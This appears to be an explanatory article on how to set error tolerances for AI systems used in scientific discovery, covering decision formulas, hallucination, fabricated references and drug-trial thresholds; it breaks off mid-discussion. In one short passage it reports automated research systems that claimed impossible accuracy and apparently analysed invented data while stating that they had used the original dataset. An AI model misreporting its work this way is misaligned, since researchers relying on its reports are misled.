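# Setting error tolerance for AI systems used in open-ended scientific discovery

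## What an error tolerance is, and what open-ended discovery changes

An error tolerance is the largest share of wrong claims that the people responsible for a piece of work will allow among the claims they accept for a stated use. The idea is familiar from manufacturing and medical testing. It has become a pressing question in science because AI systems now produce hypotheses, proofs, possible drugs and data analyses faster than researchers can check them. Many of these systems rely on large language models, which generate text using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of text. Some of their output is wrong, and some of the errors go unnoticed. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages for which an AI system produced the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and which no human has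 read or will read (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

A *candidate* is anything an AI system proposes, such as a hypothesis, proof, material or analysis, before anyone has checked it. It becomes a *claim* when someone puts it forward as true. An *undetected error* is a wrong claim that has passed all its users' checks and that they now rely on. The tolerance limits only undetected errors. If a referee finds an error in a proof before anyone uses the proof, the only loss is the referee's time.

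A laboratory can err by accepting a false claim (a false positive) or rejecting a true one (a false negative). For a given method of checking, a stricter threshold makes false positives less common and false negatives more common. A laboratory that rejected every candidate would accept no false claims but would also discover nothing, so zero tolerance for false positives is not automatically the responsible choice. Philosophers of science call the risk of harm from either error *inductive risk*.

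### One candidate, four stages

How much error is acceptable depends on what people are doing with the candidate. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied a system of several cooperating AI agents, also called Robin, to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and clear material, and it picked out ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, as a way to do so. At the proposal stage, a wrong candidate wastes little more than the computing time used to produce it. Leaving the right drug off the list is a worse mistake, so a list that is mostly wrong may still be a good one.

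The laboratory then *pursued* the candidate, meaning it spent effort testing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, build on the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it. Someone who pursues a hypothesis need not believe it, or even think it probable. Duerr and Fischer compare the decision to an investment under uncertainty, weighing the expected gain in knowledge against the resources needed to get it. They also quote Charles Sanders Peirce's complaint that hypotheses arrive in a flood while verifying each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". The error that matters here is the wasted experiment, and the practical question is how many failures a laboratory has the resources for per success. Philosophers disagree about how far this looser standard extends.

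To *accept* a candidate is to rely on it as true in later work. eCampusOntario's *Scientific Method*, an open textbook, adds that an accepted theory only has to be the best available description of its subject and is not guaranteed to be true. By May 2026, when Nature published the study, Ghareeb (2026), in a note also titled *Robin*, could cite validation in human retinal cells. Researchers who accept that result may design their next experiments around it, and if it is wrong, those experiments will be based on a mistake. They can accept only that the drug has an effect on cells in a dish, which does not establish that it saves anyone's sight.

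A doctor who prescribed ripasudil for the condition would be *acting on* the claim, and patients could be harmed if it were wrong. Levi, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, examines the view that accepting a statement is nothing more than acting on it relative to some objective. The textbook distinguishes accepting a claim from acting on it, using the example of engineers who design bridges with classical physics, which physicists no longer accept as the best description of nature. A false theory can be safe to act on within the right limits, and a claim may have enough support to guide the next experiment but far too little to guide treatment. The definition of a tolerance therefore includes a stated use. A *context of use* is a written statement of the question that a model's output will help to answer and the part it will play in the answer.

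### What open-ended work lacks

An error tolerance is relatively easy to apply to a program that reads breast scans and answers "cancer" or "no cancer". Biopsies and follow-up visits supply the correct answers for many patients, so the hospital finds out about a good share of the mistakes. Next month's patients will also be much like last month's. The hospital can therefore count errors, compare the rate with its tolerance, and adjust the program's threshold. This is even easier with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to score AI systems.

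*Open-ended discovery* is research with no known answer to check against, where nobody has fixed the question, the method or the form of the answer in advance. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes an ordinary AI task as five things that people supply: a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, a set of tools and an evaluator that decides whether the output is good enough. It contrasts this with discovery, where the problem, its representation and even the procedure for validating an answer may change during the work.

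The most obvious difficulty is that open-ended discovery has no answer key. Checking a new claim may take as much research as making it, and the available evaluator may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues point out that two explanations can fit every existing observation because the measurement cannot tell them apart, in which case generating more candidate explanations does not help.

The set of possible outputs is also unbounded. The scan reader can be wrong in two ways, and a hospital can count both, but a long proof or data analysis can be wrong in ways nobody thought to list, so nobody has a test for them.

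An error rate also depends on a stable population of problems, and discovery tends to use those problems up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the open problems that AI systems solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Once the easy problems are gone, a rate measured on them is weak evidence about the ones that remain. Developers also replace the models every few months.

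Finally, feedback is slow. A misread scan may be discovered at the patient's next appointment, but a wrong explanation of how a disease works may go undetected until a clinical trial fails years later, and that trial may never be run.

For these reasons, an error rate from known problems may not carry over to open ones. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition whose setters know the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five newer systems on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. The researchers chose the problems for difficulty as well as interest, so openness alone does not explain the gap. These results are also success rates, which differ from error rates because a system can fail to solve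 a problem without making a false claim. But if a system always gives an answer, a lower success rate means more wrong answers for each correct one.

Tests of error detection have a similar weakness. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports on AI reviewers that looked for 100 errors planted in papers. Every system missed the same seven, and all of them struggled with errors of omission. The researchers spread the planted errors evenly across categories, but they concede that nobody knows the true mix in published work. If real papers mostly contain the kinds of error that the reviewers miss, the measured detection rate is too high. A real referee cannot assume that a paper contains an error, but a system told to find the error in one is running what *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) calls "a search problem with a guaranteed target".

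### Hallucination

The best-known way for a generative model to go wrong is hallucination. People use the word loosely for anything false that an AI system produces. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, gives a stricter definition for scientific work, with three conditions:

1. The output misrepresents the thing under study, when scientists read it in the standard way for outputs of that kind.
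2. The misrepresentation is non-strategic. A physicist who ignores friction distorts the world on purpose and allows for it, whereas a hallucination is an unintended by-product.
3. The model's own generative activity produced the misrepresentation. The model did not inherit it from its training data or from the input it received.

AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. For example, it sometimes predicts a neat, compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape.

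Rathkopf measures error against the world, not the training data. Sumukh Aithal and colleagues defined hallucinations as outputs that would be very improbable given the real data, and reported a filter that removed 95% of them in experiments on synthetic data. Rathkopf objects that in science an output unlike anything in the data may be a mistake or a discovery, so filtering out such outputs would remove both.

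He gives two reasons for thinking that building a better model cannot eliminate hallucination. The first is that training data contain too little information. There are about 10^130 possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, and no realistic training set can show which regions of that space correspond to real possibilities. A model that generalises has to fill in regions that its data barely constrain, and it will get some of them wrong. The second is that real data tend to lie on thin surfaces inside a much larger space of conceivable outputs. A model that has learned several such surfaces will interpolate between them, and some of its outputs will fall in the gaps, where nothing real exists. These outputs are often plausible in each detail but wrong as a whole, which makes them hard to spot.

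In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a related result for language models with a different argument. They prove that ordinary training produces errors even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They note that a model that always answers "I don't know" is an exception, because it makes no errors. They argue that hallucination persists through later training largely because most benchmarks reward guessing by giving no credit for admitting ignorance.

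Hallucination is not strictly inevitable, because a model can avoid it by staying silent wherever its data are thin, but in research those are the places where new results are likely to be. The arguments suggest that the share of hallucinated candidates in scientific work will stay above zero, but not whether it will be one in three or one in a million.

### Other ways of being wrong

If someone mislabelled an image in the training data and the model repeats the label, the result is an *inherited error*. Rathkopf does not count this as hallucination, and the remedy also differs, because someone can in principle find and correct the bad label.

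*Faulty analysis* is the mishandling of sound material. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts such failures by where they first occur, from misreading the task to drawing a conclusion the analysis does not support. In physics, the models often retrieved the right equation but attached the wrong variables or units. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) found that in about a quarter of one agent's failures, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. That agent ran on a small model, so the share may not hold for stronger ones.

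The boundary with hallucination is blurry in practice. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two automated research systems. One reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where deliberately added noise made such scores impossible. Both seem to have sometimes run analyses on invented data while stating that they had used the original dataset.

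A *false claim of novelty* is a different kind of error, because the science can be entirely correct. The standard example involves the thousands of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which Bloom has collected on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that were already published. The Decoder reported that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

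In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how they gave GPT-5 each open problem and told it to look for an existing solution. It found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others, and its references were generally accurate. One solution was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the standard review of that paper had missed it. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had passed off the answers as its own, which does not fit Sawhney and Sellke's account. The model did the literature search it was asked to do, and a person made the error by calling the problems "unsolved".

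The same mistake recurred on Christmas Day 2025, when two young enthusiasts announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a community register of AI work on Erdős problems through June 2026. Excluding cases where people contributed significantly or knew of related literature beforehand, the register lists just over 80 AI results. For about three in ten of them, someone later found comparable earlier work. The true share may be higher, because searches can miss earlier work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its own result.

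Testing whether a hypothesis is true does not catch this error. Ghareeb and Chang state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, and no experiment on cells can confirm that. A tolerance therefore has to specify which kind of error it counts.

### What a tolerance depends on

The figure to compare with a tolerance is the *residual error rate*, the share of claims that are still wrong after checking. It follows from three other rates. The *base rate* is the share of candidates that are correct before any checking. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong candidates that a check lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct candidates that it wrongly rejects. With b, m and f for the three:

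residual error rate = (1 − b)m / [(1 − b)m + b(1 − f)]

Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct, and a check has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The check passes 45 of the 900 wrong candidates and 80 of the 100 correct ones. Of the 125 that pass, 36% are wrong. If 500 of the candidates had been correct, the same check would have left a residual error rate of about 6%. The miss rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the candidates that pass.

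Whether 36% is tolerable depends on what a correct claim is worth, how much harm a wrong one does, and whether people intend to pursue the claims or accept them. The base rate has to come from measuring how often AI systems and the human researchers they work alongside are wrong. The number of candidates also matters, because a search through thousands will turn up some that look good by chance. Statisticians address this by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of declared findings that are false.

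The miss rate depends on why errors escape notice and on which checks a field has. Mathematicians can use *formalisation*, which means rewriting a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Other fields have to rely on experiment, established theory or expert reviewers, whose time is limited. Someone also has to set the error tolerance for a given context of use, write it down and take responsibility for it.

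## Calculating how much error is worth accepting

A laboratory can work out its error tolerance from what a correct claim would be worth and what a wrong one would cost. In the simplest version, it either accepts the claim or drops it. Let p be the probability that the claim is right, B the benefit of relying on it if it is right, and L the loss from relying on it if it is wrong. B and L have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or weeks of work. Dropping the claim counts as zero. Accepting it is worth, on average,

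pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p > L/(B + L). The probability that the claim is wrong is 1 − p, so the most error worth accepting is

tolerance = B/(B + L)

The tolerance depends only on the ratio of B to L. If the harm from accepting a wrong claim equals the benefit from accepting a correct one, the tolerance is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the tolerance is 10%. The calculation needs no separate term for missing a true claim, because B is the difference in value between accepting a true claim and dropping it.

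Medicine has had the same formula since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer used it to find how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is L/(B + L) with H in place of L. They report that clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply.

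They also warn about double counting. The formula assumes that benefits and harms do not depend on p. This is false when the event a treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, also defines the disease, because the event then counts toward both the probability and the outcomes. A research manager would make a similar mistake by discounting a drug's value for the chance of failure and then entering the discounted figure as B. Benefits can also depend on p because surprising claims are often less likely to be right but more valuable if they are. A laboratory therefore needs separate figures for surprising and routine claims.

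### A worked example

Suppose an AI system searches a plant-breeding laboratory's old data and claims that a certain gene protects wheat against drought. About 30% of the system's earlier claims of this kind were right. Basing the next breeding project on this claim is worth $100,000 if the claim is right and wastes $40,000 if it is wrong. So p = 0.3, B = 100 and L = 40, with B and L in thousands of dollars.

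Accepting the claim unchecked has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2. Accepting it is barely worthwhile because its 70% chance of being wrong is just below the tolerance of 100/140, or 71%.

The laboratory could also check the claim first, by repeating the analysis on a second dataset. Let k be the cost of the check, m its miss rate and f its false alarm rate. The value of checking first and accepting only what passes is

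p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)mL − k

The first term is the benefit from correct claims that pass, and the second is the loss from wrong claims that pass. The third, k, is subtracted whatever the result. With k = 1, m = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the total is 28.5 − 2.8 − 1 = 24.7, about twelve times the value of accepting the claim unchecked.

Of 1,000 such claims, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. The check passes 285 of the correct ones and 70 of the wrong ones, so 70 of the 355 that pass are wrong. That is a residual error rate of about 20%, far below the tolerance of 71%, so the laboratory should accept the claims that pass.

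Now suppose a seed company will sell the new variety to farmers without field trials. If the claim is wrong, failed harvests bring the total loss to 1,000. The benefit stays at 100 to keep the comparison simple.

| | Loss of 40 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 71% | 9% |
| Residual error rate after the check | 20% | 20% |
| Value of accepting unchecked | 2 | −670 |
| Value of checking, then accepting what passes | 24.7 | −42.5 |
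| Value of dropping | 0 | 0 |

The claims and the check are the same as before, but the laboratory should no longer accept even the claims that pass. It can drop them or find a better check, which at the same price would need a miss rate below about 4%. It could also run the passing claims through a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks fail independently, only 2.5% of the claims that pass both are wrong, and the whole procedure is worth about 19 per claim. Independence is a strong assumption, because similar analyses may well miss the same errors.

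### When a check is worth its price

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out when a reader should ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. If verification never errs, the reader should ignore papers whose probability of being right is below k/B, trust those at or above 1 − k/L, and verify the ones in between. In the wheat example with a loss of 40, those limits are 1% and 97.5%. If verification costs BL/(B + L) or more (28.6 here), it is never worthwhile, and the reader again chooses between trusting the paper and ignoring it.

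The check in the example makes errors, which narrow the range to between about 5% and 85%. The lower limit rises because some wrong claims get through. The upper limit falls because the check rejects one correct claim in twenty, which isn't worth it when nearly all the claims are correct. Doctors deciding whether to test for tuberculosis face the same choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a "testing threshold", below which the doctor rules the disease out without a test, and a "test-treatment threshold", above which the doctor treats without one.

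The cost k is easy to underestimate. In Kuhle's model, it is the value of whatever else readers could have checked in the same time. When AI makes papers easier to write, the same readers have more papers to check, so k rises and the range of papers worth checking shrinks from both ends. In the wheat example, checking remains the best option until k reaches about 24. Many readers may also have to bear k for the same claim. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

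A check that is good enough today may not stay good enough. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that generates candidates, checks them, and retrains on the ones that pass. They derive the largest miss rate that keeps errors among newly accepted results below a chosen limit. Leaving aside repeats of earlier discoveries, which they treat separately, the condition for a tolerance t is

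m ≤ [t/(1 − t)] × [p(1 − f)/(1 − p)]

At the 9% tolerance in the example, the miss rate can be about 4% when 30% of candidates are right, but only 0.3% when 3% are. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, correct new candidates become rarer, so a check with a fixed miss rate accepts more errors for each correct candidate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap". Retraining can make it worse, because a system that learns from a wrong result may generate more like it.

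### Error thresholds for drug trials

The most detailed attempt to derive an error threshold from the harm errors cause concerns drug approval. Regulators usually require a trial design with a *type I error rate* of at most 2.5%, meaning it would pass an ineffective drug no more than 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that this convention came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and does not depend on how serious the disease is. They calculated what the rate should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

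They measured each error by its harm to patients' health. For approving an ineffective drug, they used the average severity of adverse effects from medical treatment, 0.07 on a scale where death counts as 1. For rejecting an effective one, they used the severity of the disease given existing treatments, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm to trial participants who receive a useless drug, and the longer wait for an effective drug when a trial is larger. Assuming that half of the drugs tested work, they then searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

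The best type I error rate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and cirrhosis, and too lenient for prostate cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), takes the same approach.

With a type I error rate of 27.9%, the share of approved drugs that are ineffective depends heavily on how many of the drugs tested actually work. About 22% of approved drugs would be ineffective if half the drugs tested worked, and about 72% would be if only one in ten did. Nobody has established this base rate for AI-generated candidates.

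Applying the threshold formula to the two severities gives a tolerance of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, for pancreatic cancer. This is far above 22% because it applies to the weakest drug worth approving, and most drugs that pass have better evidence. The same distinction between the weakest case and the average matters for AI output. Suppose that in a batch of 100 claims, 80 each have a 5% chance of being wrong and 20 each have a 90% chance. The batch has an error rate of 22%, well within a tolerance of 71%, but the 20 weak claims are not worth accepting. If a laboratory can tell its stronger claims from its weaker ones, it should apply the tolerance to each group separately.

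### What a wrong claim costs, and why the cost grows

The first loss from a wrong claim is usually wasted follow-up, such as the greenhouse space and staff time in the wheat example. If nobody notices the error, other researchers design studies that depend on the claim, and the money and time they spend also count toward L. The largest losses may come when somebody acts on the claim by treating a patient or planting a crop.

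The loss therefore depends on how long the error goes undetected. Suppose the wheat claim is wrong and wastes 40 at once, and four other groups each waste 20 a year building on it. After five years, L has reached 440 and the tolerance has fallen from 71% to 18.5%. That is slightly below the 20% of checked claims that are wrong, so the claim is no longer worth accepting if an error in it would take five years to find. Correct claims also spread, and B has to include everything they make possible. If benefits grew as fast as losses, the tolerance would stay the same.

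Estimates of these losses are rare. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that papers later retracted for misconduct accounted for about $58 million of direct funding from the US National Institutes of Health between 1992 and 2012. Another study it cites found that after a retraction, related articles lose 5–10% of their citations and the field receives less new funding, so some of the losses fall on researchers who did nothing wrong.

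### How errors spread

Retracted papers are an imperfect way to measure the spread. Journals retract papers for many reasons, and a plagiarised paper's findings may be true. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for only 27% of one large group of retracted papers. Researchers can also look up a retraction, but nothing warns them of an undetected error.

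Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received 34% fewer citations than the comparison papers in the year after retraction, and 53% fewer two years after. Retraction therefore slows a paper's spread considerably but does not stop it. According to another study he cites, only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction mention the retraction.

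Much of the spread seems to happen before retraction. Among 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023, 2.1% cited a paper that had been retracted by January 2024. Only about 0.5% of biomedical papers published since 2000 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most citing authors had no retraction notice to find.

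The damage is also very uneven. Gracia randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found citation records for 397. Of these, 53% were cited at least once a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. An average value of L can therefore be far too high for most errors and far too low for a few.

AI systems can pick up the same errors. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model made most of the study's readings, with little human review. The study also does not show that the retracted papers changed any model's answers.

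In medicine, the VITALITY study by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* summarises the findings. The retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of those meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guideline documents. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

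Fake research also reaches patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that such documents frequently cite a group of nearly 2,000 papers that list a fictitious research network as an author's affiliation. The network was a scheme for selling authorship. A citation in a guideline does not prove that any patient received worse treatment, so these figures are clearer evidence of exposure to error than of harm.

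### Fabricated references

Language models often produce fabricated references, which cite publications that do not exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a count of them. Their automated system searched 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, for references whose titles matched nothing in four databases.

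In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In total, the system found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. About 9% of the references it flags are false alarms. The timing of the rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Topaz and colleagues say more paper-mill activity and changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed.

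One paper in 277 is a small share, and a false reference does not make a paper's conclusion false. The trend is worrying mainly because references are among the easiest claims in a paper to check, yet authors, referees and editors had all let the false ones through. Review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

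### Chains of dependent claims

When a conclusion depends on several claims, all of them have to be right. If each of n claims has probability r of being right, and their errors are independent, they are all right with probability r^n. The wheat claims that pass the check are right about 80% of the time, so a conclusion that needs two of them is right about 64% of the time, one that needs five about 33%, and one that needs ten about 11%.

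With six claims, the chance of error passes 71%. Even with a loss of only 40, a conclusion that rests on six of these claims is not worth accepting, although each claim is worth accepting on its own. The tolerance for each claim therefore has to be much stricter than the tolerance for the conclusion. To be 90% sure of a conclusion that rests on ten claims, a laboratory needs an error rate of about 1% per claim.

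Real research can do better than this because later work sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, and a conclusion with several independent lines of support can survive the loss of one. It can also do worse if many results share one foundation, as when a single sign error invalidated three mathematical manuscripts. An AI system that writes a long analysis without stopping for outside checks is closer to the simple chain, because it treats each step as correct when it moves to the next.

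### Uncertain benefits

The calculation depends on B, which hardly anyone knows in advance in discovery. A few results probably account for most of the value, which makes past averages unreliable. Suppose 99 of every 100 correct claims are worth 5 and the remaining one is worth 9,505. The average is 100, as in the wheat example, but an ordinary correct claim is worth only 5. With a loss of 40, using 5 for B lowers the error tolerance from 71% to 11%. A laboratory that reviewed 30 correct claims would have a 74% chance of finding none of the valuable ones, and would probably conclude that B was 5.

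One reply is to use ranges, because the laboratory may only need to know whether the ratio of L to B is above or below a threshold. If 20% of the claims that pass a check are wrong, accepting them is worthwhile as long as L is less than about four times B. The laboratory can then debate whether a mistake would do four times as much harm as a success would do good, without putting an exact figure on either.

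The base rate, p, can also be given as a range. If p is anywhere from 10% to 50%, the residual error rate in the example ranges from about 49% down to 10%. Accepting the checked claims is worthwhile across that whole range if the loss is 40, and never worthwhile if the loss is 1,000. The laboratory needs a better estimate of p only if the loss is somewhere in between. An estimate of p from past experience may be too high if the laboratory now picks the most striking of thousands of candidates, because striking results are more likely to be flukes.

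In value-of-information analysis, decision analysts calculate how much a better estimate would be worth by comparing the expected result of the best choice on present knowledge with the expected result if they knew the uncertain figure before choosing. In the original example, a perfect check would let the laboratory accept only correct claims, for an average of 30. Accepting everything unchecked yields an average of 2, so knowing for certain whether a claim is correct is worth 28. The cheap check provides 23.7 of that 28, before subtracting its cost.

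The same method applies to the loss. Suppose a claim has passed the check, and L is equally likely to be 40 or 1,000. Accepting the claim loses money on average, so the laboratory should drop it. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would accept the claim at 40 and drop it at 1,000, gaining about 36 on average. Asking the seed company about its plans for field trials may therefore be worth more than another analysis of the gene. If the laboratory already knows that L is 1,000, the cheap check is worth nothing, because the laboratory would drop the claim whatever the result.

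### Losses that fall on other people

In the seed example, the laboratory itself might lose only 40 and the farmers 960. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will correctly calculate a tolerance of 71%, but counting everyone's losses gives 9%. Something similar may explain the fabricated references, since a publisher pays to check them and readers suffer most of the harm if it doesn't.

A regulator can respond by setting the threshold itself. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) suggests a type I error rate for drug trials of roughly C/4R, where C is the cost of the trial and R the revenue from an approved drug. A company that weighs its expected profit will run a trial only if the chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that an ineffective drug is approved is at most the type I error rate, so if that rate is C/4R, no more than a quarter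 of approvals can be false. If the rate were above C/R, companies could profit by testing drugs they knew to be useless, and nearly all approvals could be false.

This protection depends on trials being expensive. A journal that receives AI-written papers has less protection, because submitting a paper costs its author very little. As C approaches zero, the journal's error rate must also approach zero to discourage worthless submissions. The journal would have to check papers far more strictly or make submission more expensive.

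### Harms that are hard to price

Some people will object to putting a death or an extinct species on the same scale as a research grant. Montazerhodjat and Lo used such a scale, with weights for ill health from 0.005 for mild anaemia to 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. They acknowledge that dying patients and a drug company's shareholders may weigh the same errors very differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm by a number that reflects how much the decision-maker cares about it. In the wheat example, giving losses double weight lowers the tolerance from 71% to 56%. The formula doesn't determine whose weights to use, which is part of the philosophical dispute over inductive risk.

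Any error threshold already in use implies a judgment about how the harm of a wrong result compares with the benefit of a correct one, even if nobody has stated it. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from the usual 2.5% threshold to find what kind of disease would justify it. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, it was a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. A journal's editors could do the same. If they accept that 20% of the claims they publish will be wrong, they are assuming that a wrong claim does at most four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

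An institution can set a hard limit on the risk of irreversible harm that no expected benefit may override. The case for a limit is strongest when people would discover an error too late to stop the loss, as with the release of a self-spreading organism. The limit should cover all uses together, since a thousand decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add up to a risk of about one in a thousand. It also has to be above zero, or it would forbid almost everything, so somebody still has to judge how much risk is too much.

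A limit on false approvals does harm when it is too strict, because trials then reject more drugs that work. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, a conventional trial, which has the stricter limit and 90% power, rejects 10% of effective drugs, while the trial they consider best for pancreatic cancer would reject about 1%. For patients with no other treatment, the stricter limit is more dangerous than the looser one.

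## Whether hypotheses can be held to a looser standard than results

The threshold formula applies when a laboratory is about to rely on a claim. Much of what AI systems produce comes earlier, as hypotheses that researchers then test. Many people argue that errors at this stage do little harm because testing will expose them. On this view, a laboratory can accept an AI system whose hypotheses are mostly wrong and still hold its published results to a strict standard.

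The argument draws on a distinction made by the philosophers Hans Reichenbach, in 1938, and later Karl Popper. They separated the *context of discovery*, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they show that it deserves belief. For Popper, the merit of a hypothesis depends only on how it performs in tests, not on where it came from.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Researchers can inspect every number inside a trained network, but they usually cannot work out what rule it follows. Some philosophers conclude that scientists cannot justify claims they reach with its help. Duede replies that this opacity is a problem only when scientists treat the network's output as a finding. If they use the output only to find a promising idea, and justify that idea by other means, they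 do not have to justify the output.

In one example, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. Further analysis identified the three measurements that contributed most to its accuracy. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, and revised it into a theorem they could prove. The proof does not depend on the network, so the network's errors do not make the theorem less certain.

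His other example is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede treats the network's success as a reason to revise the theory, but not as evidence for the revised version. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score with a model that had only two parameters, so the geophysicists had not needed an opaque network to predict aftershocks this well.

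Duede's argument depends on scientists justifying an idea by different means from those that produced it. An AI system that proposes a hypothesis and then runs the only analysis supporting it does not meet this condition.

### Alexander's box and the cost of testing

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a bolder case for tolerating errors. He imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander argues that this box would be the most valuable object in the world, and guesses that it still would be if only 10% or 1% of the hypotheses were true. Even 0.1% seems "pretty good" to him. He thinks good ideas are scarcer than people who can test them, and that if the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not tested relativity, someone else would have.

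Discussing Socrates' defence of inquiry in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) concludes that if knowledge is worth about 1,000 times the effort of seeking it, the search is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

Alexander also assumes that people can easily discard the failures. Suppose instead that a test passes every true hypothesis and 5% of the false ones:

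| Share of hypotheses that are true | Tests per true hypothesis | Share of passing hypotheses that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98% |

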